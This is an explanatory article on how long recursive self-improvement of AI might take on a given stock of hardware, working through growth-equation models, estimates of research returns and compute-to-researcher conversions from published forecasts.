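# How long recursive self-improvement would take from a given amount of computing power: the probability estimates

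## What exactly is being estimated?

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research. Nobody knows how long this would take once it began on a given stock of computing hardware. Since 2023, several modellers have estimated the duration using probability distributions, which span from a few weeks to many decades.

The idea goes back to I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) describes a machine that could outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence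 far behind. The argument includes no durations, so the second machine might take an afternoon or ten years to design.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002), then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, described the loop more definitely in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*. He proposed a "seed AI", an AI designed to understand, modify and recursively improve itself. He called human culture a case of weak self-improvement, because it has grown at an accelerating rate while the brains that produce it have stayed about the same. A seed AI would be a strong case, because each gain would also improve whatever was making the gains. He did not offer this as a shortcut to AI, and he expected human programmers to dominate the early stages. He said he had "no idea how fast" progress would be in the later stages, when it could continue without programmers.

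The word "self" has come to be used more loosely since then. LessWrong's wiki entry *Seed AI* describes a program that rewrites its own source code without human intervention. Recent forecasts describe many copies of a model, running in data centres, that work much like an AI company's research staff. They write code, run experiments and train a successor. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, counts both as recursive self-improvement, along with cases where people still do almost all of the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. Under this broad definition, the process can be under way without an explosion, so anyone estimating how long it takes has to say what counts as its beginning and its end.

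### A start, a finish and a stock of hardware

The completion time is the calendar time between a stated start and end point, and published estimates use very different ones. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy covers the period before AI matches people at all mental work. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, calculated the numbers behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, and published a revamped model that December. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, begins once AI has taken over AI research. Other models, several of which Ord discusses, end at a mathematical singularity, when the modelled quantity becomes infinite.

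| Estimate | Start | Finish |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2023) | AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could readily automate 100% of them |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | A "superhuman coder" | Artificial superintelligence |
| Forethought | Deployment of AI that can do all AI research ("ASARA") | The effective limits of software |
| Singularity models, in Ord | Any chosen level of capability | Infinite capability |

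All of these endpoints are somewhat arbitrary. Davidson called his own starting point "fairly arbitrary". A few isolated successes such as self-driving could meet a 5% threshold, and at 50% AI might already be transforming the economy. The estimate also depends on which tasks are counted. The same simulation gives a median of 2.9 years for tasks in the general economy and 4.3 years for tasks in software and hardware research. As Davidson notes, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* measures the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. That period starts about where Davidson's ends, so the two durations could be added together but not meaningfully compared.

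*AI 2027* and Forethought have fairly similar starting points but different endpoints. *AI 2027* starts from a superhuman coder, which matches the best people at programming but lags behind them in research judgement. Forethought starts from ASARA (AI Systems for AI R&D Automation), by which it means AI that can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally able systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden judge that the two are probably close. Kokotajlo and Lifland stop at an AI that beats the best human professional at every cognitive task, by twice the margin that separates the best professional from the median one. The Forethought simulation runs toward the point where software can improve no further, which Davidson and Houlden put 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) beyond the start. They also state their result in a different unit, the number of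 years of progress at recent rates that would fit into a single year.

How much the endpoints matter depends on the shape of the curve. Ord retells an example from Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 considered AI taking over the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and by the end of year four the speed is infinite. The choice of finish hardly matters, since ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, take all but a day or two of the four years. The choice of start matters a great deal, because starting the clock one doubling later cuts the four years to two. If each doubling took longer than the last, much of the time would be spent near the end, and the choice of finish would matter most. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. The model must stop describing the world at some point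 before the singularity, the date when it predicts infinite speed.

These definitions also depend on hardware. To have a superhuman coder, a company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best coder. The same program might not qualify at a company with a tenth of the chips. The estimates also make different assumptions about hardware during the period they measure. Davidson lets chips improve and spending rise. Kokotajlo and Lifland allow no increase in the computing power used for training. Forethought holds computing power constant, an assumption that Davidson and Houlden call conservative. A large acceleration that comes from better software alone, on fixed hardware, is a software intelligence explosion. Solomonoff's example does not fit this definition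 because the hardware improves.

### When it starts, whether it accelerates, how long it lasts

People often merge the questions of when recursive self-improvement will start, whether it will speed up, and how long it will take. A completion time concerns only the last two. Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's page of quotations from his paper. He was wrong about the date, but that doesn't weaken his argument about recursive self-improvement.

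Kokotajlo and Lifland separate the questions by assuming that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and forecasting from there. A reader who thinks that date is five years too early can still make some use of their durations, but a later start would probably come with more hardware, which could change how long the rest takes.

Acceleration and duration are harder to distinguish. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, introduced the problem with a nuclear pile, while warning that he was not arguing by analogy. In a pile, each neutron leads on average to k further neutrons, and the reaction dies out if k is below one and grows if k is above one. Yudkowsky used k as a metaphor for the returns on reinvested intelligence, with a "fizzle" below one, "combustion" slightly above it and an "explosion" well above it.

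The physics in his example also shows that k alone does not determine how fast growth happens. Enrico Fermi's pile in Chicago in 1942 had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron output doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow because a small fraction of the neutrons arrived late, from the breakdown of fission products. Yudkowsky notes that if the pile had reached 1.0006 on its immediate neutrons alone, output would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times faster at the same k. The essay *Why AI may not foom* objects for this reason that the picture offers little insight into the timescale of self-improvement. Estimating a duration also requires the generation time, which is the time for one full round of the feedback loop. For AI, that is the time from one system to the successor that replaces it in research.

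A self-sustaining process does not have to accelerate. Its doublings get shorter if it accelerates, but a pile with a constant k keeps the same doubling time throughout. An accelerating process can still take a long time. If the first doubling takes fifty years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the whole run lasts a century. A slowing process can finish quickly if it starts fast and does not have far to go. If the first doubling takes one week and each later one takes 20% longer than the last, ten doublings take half a year.

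### Units and probabilities

Modellers measure hardware in operations per second, usually floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating-point operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. They measure a training run by its total number of operations (FLOP). Forethought considers a case in which ASARA takes 10<sup>28</sup> operations to train. Training it in 100 days would take machines that sustain about 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second. Ten times as many machines would finish in ten days, if the work divides cleanly among them. Many forecasts also use "effective compute", which Davidson defines as physical computing power multiplied by the quality of the software. If the software becomes twice as good, each operation counts as two.

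A doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double. It differs from the generation time, which is how long one round of the loop takes, because a round may bring more or less than a doubling. Ord compares two loops that both have a doubling time of one second. The first doubles its input in one-second rounds, while the second multiplies its input by four in two-second rounds, so its generation time is twice as long.

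The median of a distribution is the value with half of the probability on either side. An 80% credible interval leaves out the lowest and highest tenths of the probability, so whoever states one believes there is an 80% chance that the true value lies inside it. These probabilities are degrees of belief, because nobody has observed even one full run of recursive self-improvement, let alone enough runs to count how often it takes a year.

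Modellers mostly obtain such distributions by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer runs the model many times, each time drawing the uncertain inputs at random from ranges the modeller chose, and the spread of the results is the distribution. One input in the Forethought model is how much faster software progress becomes when ASARA arrives. Davidson and Houlden draw it from between 2 and 32 times, with every doubling equally likely, so a value between 2 and 4 comes up as often as one between 16 and 32. The simulation shows what the modellers' guesses imply when combined but adds no evidence, and Davidson and Houlden list "garbage in, garbage out" among the limitations of their work.

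The results usually need a logarithmic scale. In Davidson's simulation the 1st percentile is 0.3 years and the 99th is 28 years, and Yudkowsky has considered intelligence explosions lasting days or even seconds. On a linear axis that gives each year one centimetre, a day takes up less than a thirtieth of a millimetre. A logarithmic axis gives every factor of ten the same width, so one day to ten days gets as much room as three years to thirty.

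Some people claim that the completion time has a bimodal distribution, with one peak at very short durations and another at very long ones. They have to specify the scale, because the number of peaks can depend on it. For example, suppose the distribution is an even mixture of two exponential distributions, one with a mean of a week and the other with a mean of ten years. It has a single peak at zero when plotted as probability per year, but two peaks, near a week and near ten years, when plotted as probability per factor of ten.

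### Where the disagreement comes from

Most of the disagreement about duration comes from two assumptions. The first is the starting compute, which is the hardware available at the beginning of the process to run the AI researchers and their experiments. The second is how much of the work consists of serial steps, which cannot begin until the previous step ends, however much hardware is available.

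Early writers considered both. Good expected computers to reach a pulse rate perhaps a million times that of the brain, but he still thought an ultraintelligent machine would need to be "ultraparallel", with a great many operations going on at once, according to a passage on organism.earth. In 2002, Yudkowsky stressed sequential speed. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while chips of that time could already execute billions of steps one after another. He also doubted that the amount of hardware would stay fixed, since a project with an important result might attract the money for hundreds of times as much.

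Fast thinking does not remove the wait for experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that superhuman coders speed up the writing of code about a hundredfold, but they expect a much smaller gain for research as a whole because experiments still take time to run. Extra hardware shortens the wait only where the work can be split into pieces that run side by side. Suppose that the process takes ten generations of AI, and that each needs a training run of at least a month, however much hardware is available. The whole process then takes at least ten months. If better software could cut each run to a day, the minimum would fall to ten days.

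## How is a feedback loop turned into a number of months?

Ord points out that several recent models of recursive self-improvement borrow an equation from the economics of growth. The economist Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to explain why US productivity growth had not sped up even though the country had been adding researchers for decades. This meant that growth could not simply be proportional to the number of researchers. Jones's explanation was that ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

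The equation is now influential outside economics. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's approach to safety in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They cite research on economic growth models as their reason for finding a runaway feedback loop plausible.

### The equation

Applied to AI software, the equation is

dA/dt = c · A<sup>1−β</sup> · E<sup>λ</sup>

Here A is the software level, meaning how much AI work a fixed amount of hardware yields relative to a baseline, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. E is the amount of research labour, and c is a constant that reflects how productive each researcher is.

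The exponent λ (lambda) measures how strongly progress responds to more labour. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the speed of progress by 2<sup>λ</sup>. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers working on the same problems at the same time duplicate one another's efforts.

The exponent β (beta) measures how fast new ideas become harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the speed into a percentage growth rate:

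growth rate of A = c · A<sup>−β</sup> · E<sup>λ</sup>

With the same staff, each doubling of A, the quality of the software, divides its percentage growth rate by 2<sup>β</sup>. The rate therefore halves with each doubling if β is 1 and stays constant if β is 0.

So far the labour comes from outside the equation. In recursive self-improvement it comes from the software itself. Suppose that AI does all of the research and that the stock of hardware is fixed. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E = kA, where k depends on the amount of hardware. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, make this substitution. So do Davidson and Houlden in the Forethought model, though they also include a fixed supply of computing power for experiments, which Chan and colleagues leave out for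 simplicity. Putting kA in place of E gives

growth rate of A = g · (A/A<sub>0</sub>)<sup>ε</sup>, where ε = λ − β

A<sub>0</sub> is the initial software level and g is its initial growth rate. The feedback exponent, ε (epsilon), determines how the growth rate then changes. Each doubling of A doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>λ</sup>. It also uses up ideas, which divides the growth rate by 2<sup>β</sup>.

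Economists usually compare these two effects as a ratio, r = λ/β, the returns to research effort. The dividing line is r = 1, where they cancel. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by 23%, so the next doubling comes sooner. If β is instead 0.8, every doubling takes equally long. If it is 1.1, each doubling takes 23% longer than the one before, so the software still improves without limit, but ever more slowly.

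Ord uses r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, whose threshold is also 1. When his r is above 1, this equation reaches infinity at a finite date, though he shows that slightly different equations can outgrow every exponential without doing so.

### Seventeen months

Chan and colleagues' September 2026 paper has more than 20 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Tom Davidson. Its supplementary material contains a short calculation that shows how to get a duration from the equation.

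The calculation uses λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of estimates for three subfields of AI research. These values make ε 0.39 and r about 1.39. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>0.39</sup>, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before.

Chan and colleagues also need the length of the first doubling, which they set at 4.5 months based on recent estimates of how fast better software alone has been reducing the computing power needed to train a system to a given level. The second doubling takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and the ninth half a month. The growth rate reaches ten times its starting value after about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine to keep the sum simple. The nine doublings take about 17 months in total. By then, progress that would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks.

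The 17 months therefore run from full automation of AI research to a tenfold faster pace, when the software has doubled nine times and is 512 times better than at the start. As in Solomonoff's example, the early doublings take most of the time. The first three take 10.5 months, and a tenth would add less than two weeks.

The total is proportional to the time the first doubling takes, so the 4.5-month figure matters. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), the post by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill from which Chan and colleagues take their λ and β, uses a slower rate of software progress in one of its calculations, about a threefold improvement a year. At that rate the first doubling takes 7.5 months, and the same nine doublings take 29 months instead of 17.

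### A formula for any finite gain

The same equation gives the time to reach any chosen level of software. At level A, the software improves at a speed of g · A · (A/A<sub>0</sub>)<sup>ε</sup>. A small improvement therefore takes the size of the improvement divided by that speed. Adding up these small times from A<sub>0</sub> to a level G times higher gives

T = (1 − G<sup>−ε</sup>) / (ε · g)

If ε is exactly 0, this expression becomes 0/0, and the formula for exponential growth, T = ln G / g, applies instead, where ln is the natural logarithm.

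The table applies the formula to two gains. It changes only ε and keeps the starting pace of Chan and colleagues, so g is ln 2/4.5, or about 0.154 per month. The figures illustrate how the equation behaves, and nobody has proposed them as a forecast.

| ε | Time to a thousandfold gain | Time to a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 15.5 months | 16.6 months |
| 0 | 45 months | 90 months |
| −0.39 | 230 months (19 years) | 3,600 months (300 years) |

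All three rows start at the same speed, so the difference between about 15 months and 19 years comes entirely from whether the doublings get shorter or longer. Raising ε from 0 to 0.39 takes about 30 months off the time needed for a thousandfold gain, while lowering it to −0.39 adds 185.

The table also shows how much the choice of endpoint matters when progress slows. A millionfold gain is at the low end of Davidson and Houlden's range for the limits of software. Going from a thousandfold to a millionfold gain takes about one more month if ε is 0.39, but more than 280 years if ε is −0.39.

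The formula gives slightly shorter times than Chan and colleagues' calculation, with a 512-fold gain taking 15.2 months instead of 17. Their calculation assumes progress speeds up only after the first doubling, which takes 4.5 months, whereas the formula assumes it speeds up from the first day, which shortens that doubling to 3.9 months. The gap between the two methods is tiny compared with the uncertainty from ε.

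### Where lambda and beta come from

Nobody can yet measure λ and β in an AI company that has fully automated its research. Modellers estimate them from past research by people and assume the same exponents will hold after automation.

The simplest way to estimate r uses two growth rates. Suppose research labour and the output A both grow at steady percentage rates. A's growth can stay steady only if the extra labour exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which means that λ times the growth rate of labour must equal β times the growth rate of A. The ratio r, which is λ/β, is therefore the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of labour.

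*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) applies this to the American economy. From 1948 to 2014, productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research input by 5.15%, so r was about 0.27. The data come from the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, whose central estimate corresponds to an r of 0.32. If AI software followed the same pattern, a software intelligence explosion would be impossible.

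Other technologies look very different. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reports that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This is weaker evidence against acceleration than it sounds, because chip density grew by about 35% a year while the research effort behind it grew by only about 6.8%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 5. Effort here is measured as research spending converted into researchers, so it includes money for equipment, and the r for labour alone would be lower.

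Estimating λ and β separately is much harder than estimating their ratio, r. If labour and output both rise along smooth curves, many pairs of exponents fit the record equally well. In the American data, the two series have a correlation of 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that the 67 years of data are worth about three independent observations for telling λ and β apart. Their best fit has λ at 1.33 and β at 5.42, with standard errors of roughly 0.8 and 2.5. They could not rule out, at the usual level of statistical significance, that λ was zero, which would mean research input had no effect. Once they excluded negative values of λ, they estimated r fairly precisely, at 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06.

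The number of months depends on the difference between λ and β, but the data mostly give their ratio, r. If r is 1.39, as Chan and colleagues' averages imply, and progress starts at their pace, a thousandfold gain takes 15.5 months with λ at 1.40, 20 months with λ at 1, and 29 months with λ at 0.5. Knowing r exactly would settle whether progress accelerates, but the duration would still be uncertain by a factor of about two.

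### Estimates for AI software

Ho and Whitfill wrote their post for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. They looked at computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. They measured output using existing estimates of how fast software had improved in each field, and input using the number of papers published each year, according to OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly work. The paper count is a proxy for the number of researchers, with the advantage that it gives more weight to more productive researchers.

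They had only one average rate of software progress for each field, which is too little to determine the exponents directly, so they used Bayesian inference, following a method from Erdil and colleagues. They began with broad probability distributions for the unknown parameters, chosen so that steady exponential growth was the typical outcome. They then gave more weight to the values under which the equation, with some randomness added, would have produced the observed progress. With so little data, the initial distributions are bound to influence the result.

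Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with language models the highest. Chan and colleagues quote 90% credible intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last, for language models, is entirely above 1. The central estimates suggest acceleration in all three fields, but the intervals for the other two include values below 1, where progress slows from the first doubling onwards. The 17-month figure is a single point in what must be a very wide distribution.

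The λ of 1.40 also seems odd, because it implies that ten times as many researchers would make progress 25 times faster, although they would presumably get in one another's way. Ho and Whitfill themselves call earlier estimates unrealistic for having a λ above 1. They blame the shortage of data and hope that the ratio is still sound. If it is, a λ of 1 or less gives a more believable duration of at least 20 months for a thousandfold gain, instead of 15.5.

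The same post contains a second estimate, much less favourable to acceleration, which uses a combination of OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025 as the input. Ho and Whitfill estimate that the company's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They give computing power two thirds of the weight because it took up roughly two thirds of the research budget. The combined input then grew about 3.2-fold a year, while software efficiency grew about threefold a year. This puts r, the ratio of the growth rates, at about 0.96, slightly below the dividing line.

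Even this figure depends on labour and computing power growing together. With hardware fixed, only labour can grow. Ho and Whitfill consider a simple case (Cobb-Douglas) in which the two can partly replace each other and a 1% increase in labour raises total research input by a third of 1%. The relevant r is then a third as large, which brings all their central estimates below 1.

Chan and colleagues do not make this deduction. Cutting their λ to a third gives an ε of about −0.54, and a thousandfold gain then takes about 40 years. This is again only an illustration, and the deduction would be smaller if AI researchers could get by with fewer or smaller experiments. But the deduction changes the result much more than any plausible correction to the first doubling time could.

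### How the estimates could be biased

Chan and colleagues list several reasons why the true r may differ from these estimates. The most serious for a process on fixed hardware is that past software gains came while computing power was growing very fast, and some of them may have depended on the extra hardware. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger improvements in large training runs than in small ones. Someone who credits the whole improvement to researchers will overestimate what they could do without new chips.

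Davidson describes a related effect. Each increase in hardware may have opened up new easy discoveries (algorithms that work only at the new scale and that nobody had yet had reason to look for). On fixed hardware, such discoveries would stop. Both effects mean that the historical r is too high for a software intelligence explosion, though nobody has established by how much. A 28% reduction would lower Chan and colleagues' estimate of r from 1.39 to 1 and lengthen the time needed for a thousandfold gain from 15.5 months to 45.

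The measure of labour is also doubtful, but here the error could go either way. Chan and colleagues describe it as a count of authors who published in a field, whereas Ho and Whitfill describe it as a count of papers. Either count depends on where one draws the field's boundary, and ideas often cross it. For example, language models use "residual connections", shortcuts that carry information past a layer of a neural network, and the idea owes much to work in computer vision. Counting only language papers leaves that work out, but counting all vision papers as well would include many that never helped language models.

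The effect of leaving researchers out of the count depends on whether their number grew faster or more slowly than the number of those included. Ho and Whitfill think that staff and computing power probably grew more slowly in universities than in AI companies. If so, adding academic research to their OpenAI figures would lower the growth of the input and raise r. If that growth fell from 3.2-fold to 2.2-fold a year, for example, the estimate of r would rise from 0.96 to about 1.4, enough to turn a slowing process into an accelerating one. They also mention that methods from outside the large companies may be much less useful if nobody knows whether they work at the largest scale, which is a reason not to count outside researchers.

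A more basic difficulty is how to measure output, because software can become more efficient in two ways. Greater inference efficiency lets the same chips run more copies of a system of a given ability. Greater training efficiency reduces the computing power needed to produce a system of a given ability, so a company with fixed hardware can train a better one. The equation that converts A into research labour, E = kA, holds exactly for inference efficiency, but the existing estimates of r measure training efficiency.

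To use them anyway, one has to decide how many extra researchers a better system is equivalent to. Chan and colleagues assume that doubling training efficiency is equivalent to doubling the number of researchers, an assumption they call "potentially questionable". With their values of λ and β, progress accelerates only if doubling training efficiency increases the effective workforce by at least 65%. Below that, the growing difficulty of finding ideas outweighs the increase in the workforce.

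The true value of r may be higher than they assume. Chan and colleagues point out that an enormous number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace a single genius, and Ho and Whitfill remark that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, would probably change little. If ability matters that much, a smarter system could be worth far more than doubling the number of researchers. Ord regards the efficiency version of the model as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could always work on making AI more intelligent when that helped more than making it cheaper to run. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as further training on particular skills or better tools for the system to use, which would make their values of r too low.

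## How much does the starting compute matter?

Hardware enters the growth equation through k, the number that converts software into research labour in E = kA. With the same software, a company with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many AI researchers. How much time this saves depends on λ and on whether the research is limited by labour or by something else.

### From chips to researchers

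Chan and colleagues estimate the size of the workforce in tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. By their reckoning, OpenAI alone has enough hardware for running models to generate about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens a day. To find out how many tokens correspond to one researcher's working day, they use RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that both AI agents and human experts have attempted. In runs of up to eight hours, the models produced about 5 × 10<sup>5</sup> tokens on average. Dividing the first number by the second gives

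10<sup>13</sup> / (5 × 10<sup>5</sup>) = 2 × 10<sup>7</sup>

or 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way, which makes the range 2 million to 200 million. The leading AI companies currently employ thousands.

This calculation assumes that an expert-level AI researcher would need about as much computing power as today's systems, and that all the hardware now serving OpenAI's customers would go to research. If OpenAI kept nine tenths of that hardware for customers, the rest could run 2 million AI researchers. The RE-Bench figure measures how much the models wrote, not whether the result was worth a day of an expert's time.

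The method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025), which shows how much depends on the conversion from tokens to people. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's daily output from both its hardware and its usage. The hardware estimate assumed computing power for running models equivalent to about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and gave 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The usage estimate assumed about 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day at 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for other customers, and gave 20 trillion. The two agree reasonably well, and the median estimate was 19 trillion.

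The number of tokens that equals a day of human work is much less certain. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would make OpenAI's output equal to that of 80 million workers. But OpenAI's main model at the time, GPT-5, needed 100,000 to a million tokens for software tasks that take a person one hour, according to tests by METR, which measures what AI systems can do. At that rate, the same output equals that of 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two estimates into a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

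### Counting brains instead

An older way to count AI workers is to divide the hardware's computing power by an estimate of the brain's. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (Carlsmith, 2020), Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy thinks it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. He puts less than 10% probability on needing more than 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s.

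Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's hardware for running models can do about 10<sup>25</sup> operations a day. The table shows how many brains' worth of computation that would be.

| Operations per second for one brain | Where the figure comes from | Brains on 10<sup>25</sup> operations a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>13</sup> | Low end of Carlsmith's estimate from brain cells | 12 million |
| 10<sup>15</sup> | Probably enough, according to Carlsmith | 120,000 |
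| 10<sup>17</sup> | High end of his estimate from brain cells | 1,200 |
| 10<sup>21</sup> | An estimate by Tim Dettmers | About a tenth of one |

A simulated brain that never slept could work three eight-hour shifts a day, which would triple these numbers but barely narrow the range. Epoch AI rounds the second row to 100,000 and says this is about 500 times smaller than its own estimate of 7 million, but the difference is only a factor of 70.

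The range is so wide because nobody knows how much of the brain's detail a computer would have to copy. Carlsmith starts by counting the signals that neurons send each other through connections called synapses. The brain has 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, and he thinks each neuron fires between once a second and once every ten seconds, which makes 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> signals a second. Simple models need about one operation per signal, and he allows up to 100 in case the real process is more complicated. Neuroscientists can't say how many are needed because they can't reliably measure how a neuron turns its inputs into outputs in a living, behaving animal.

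He also tried scaling up from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated that the retina does 10<sup>9</sup> calculations a second, assuming that it detects edges and motion. Recent neural networks that predict the retina's signals use 10,000 to 100,000 times as many. The brain is between 10<sup>3</sup> and 10<sup>6</sup> times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, cells, synapses or energy use. Combining these figures gives estimates for the brain from 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s.

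Even a correct figure would only show that a certain amount of hardware is enough. Carlsmith compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which tells a builder how many bricks are enough but not how few would do. *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near*, a reply to Dettmers, similarly objects to treating 10<sup>21</sup> as settled. It argues that present-day algorithms that imitate the brain take a lot of computing power to scale up, but have had little of the engineering that makes software efficient.

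The token method avoids these problems because it measures systems that already exist. It is the better guide if AI researchers are built like today's language models. But it is still a forecast, because it uses today's systems to predict how much computing power a system that can do all of the research would need.

### Ten times the hardware

If C is the amount of hardware, research labour is proportional to C × A. The growth equation raises labour to the power λ, so the speed of progress at a given software level A is proportional to C<sup>λ</sup>. The time needed for a given gain is therefore proportional to C<sup>−λ</sup>.

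| λ | Ten times the hardware shortens the process by | A hundred times the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 1.40 | 25 times | 630 times |

The last row uses Chan and colleagues' λ. If λ is at most 1, as in Jones's growth theory, ten times the hardware could shorten the process at most tenfold.

The second column of results also shows how uncertainty about the workforce affects the completion time. Chan and colleagues' range runs from 2 million to 200 million researchers, a factor of 100. With λ at 0.5, this alone makes the completion time uncertain by a factor of ten.

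More hardware does not change ε, so it cannot turn a slowing process into an accelerating one, but it can make the process much shorter. In the earlier illustration with ε at −0.39, a thousandfold gain took 19 years. With a hundred times the hardware and λ at 0.5, the same gain would take 23 months.

Chan and colleagues calculate the 17 months from the recent pace of progress, which human researchers set with some help from AI, so the figure does not depend on their 20 million researchers. If the workforce suddenly became 20 million, the equation would predict a jump in speed on the first day. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier AI companies employ around 10,000 people in total, not all of them researchers, so 20 million would be a 2,000-fold increase. With λ at 0.5, progress would become 45 times faster and the first doubling would take three days. With λ at 1, it would take less than two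 hours.

Few people would believe the second figure. Chan and colleagues warn that economists have checked these equations only against growth of a few percent a year, and that the equations may fail for very large amounts of labour. Forethought's range for this jump is much lower, at 2 to 32 times. If λ is well below 1 for such a large increase, or if the need to run experiments slows the AI researchers, most of the extra labour is wasted.

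### Would the hardware already be there?

How much hardware is available at the start may depend on what held AI back until then. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) discusses a forecast by Moravec, Solomonoff and others that computers more powerful than the brain would become cheap within a few decades, and that software for human-level AI would follow within about two decades after that. Critics replied that having powerful hardware does not mean knowing how to write the software.

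In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of the argument, the neuroscientist and futurist Anders Sandberg says that if the critics were right, hardware would keep improving for years after it became good enough to run one human-level AI. By the time somebody found the software, there would be enough hardware to run many copies at once, or fewer copies at high speed. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* calls this surplus the "compute overhang", and mentions an influential view that inventing the algorithms sooner would be safer because the surplus would be smaller.

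Suppose the price of computing halves every two years and the software arrives twenty years late. A project could then run about 1,000 copies for what one copy would have cost twenty years earlier. If λ is 0.5, meaning that research speed grows with the square root of the number of copies, research would go about 32 times faster than with a single copy.

If hardware is what limits AI, the first human-level system will appear as soon as the largest projects have enough computing power to run it. It will take up nearly all of their machines, leaving little room for copies, and progress will depend on how fast they can add hardware. Sandberg concludes that software optimists should expect an early and fairly gradual intelligence explosion, while pessimists should expect a late and sudden one. He finds it hard to make a coherent case for a late but gradual one.

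Sandberg's own explanation of why software might be late supports a coherent argument that a large surplus of hardware would be of little help. He suggests that AI depends on rare insights, on experiments that take time, and on work that does not go much faster with more people. He doubts that 10,000 people could achieve more in one year than 1,000 people working on the same thing for ten. These limits would also slow down AIs doing the research. In terms of the equation, a low λ explains both why the software took so long and why the surplus would help so little. With λ at 0.2, a thousand copies would make progress only four times faster than one. The surplus leads to a sudden explosion only if the AIs escape the limits that delayed people, for instance by thinking faster. Salamon (2011) lists this possibility first among her reasons to expect a rapid transition, since the hardware available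 when late software arrives might run it "at far more than human speeds".

Since 2010 the argument has gained another basis, which does not depend on software arriving late. Training an AI system takes far more computation than running it, because training means running it an enormous number of times. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, for example, played about 5 million games of Go while it learned. Whoever has just trained a human-level system therefore has the hardware to run a great many copies. Holden Karnofsky estimated in a 2022 blog post, quoted by a commenter under *Counting AGIs*, that the computing power used to create the first human-level system could run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

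Another commenter there doubts that a copy will take so little compute to run. He expects the first AI capable of transforming the world to need every available trick, including huge amounts of computation while it works. One transformative system might then require a swarm of millions of copies, leaving little or no surplus.

How serious this is depends on how many extra tokens an expert-level AI researcher needs. If it needed a thousand times as many as Chan and colleagues assume, OpenAI's hardware could run 20,000 of them, still more than the staff of any AI company. If it needed a hundred thousand times as many, the hardware could run only 200, and the human staff would do most of the work.

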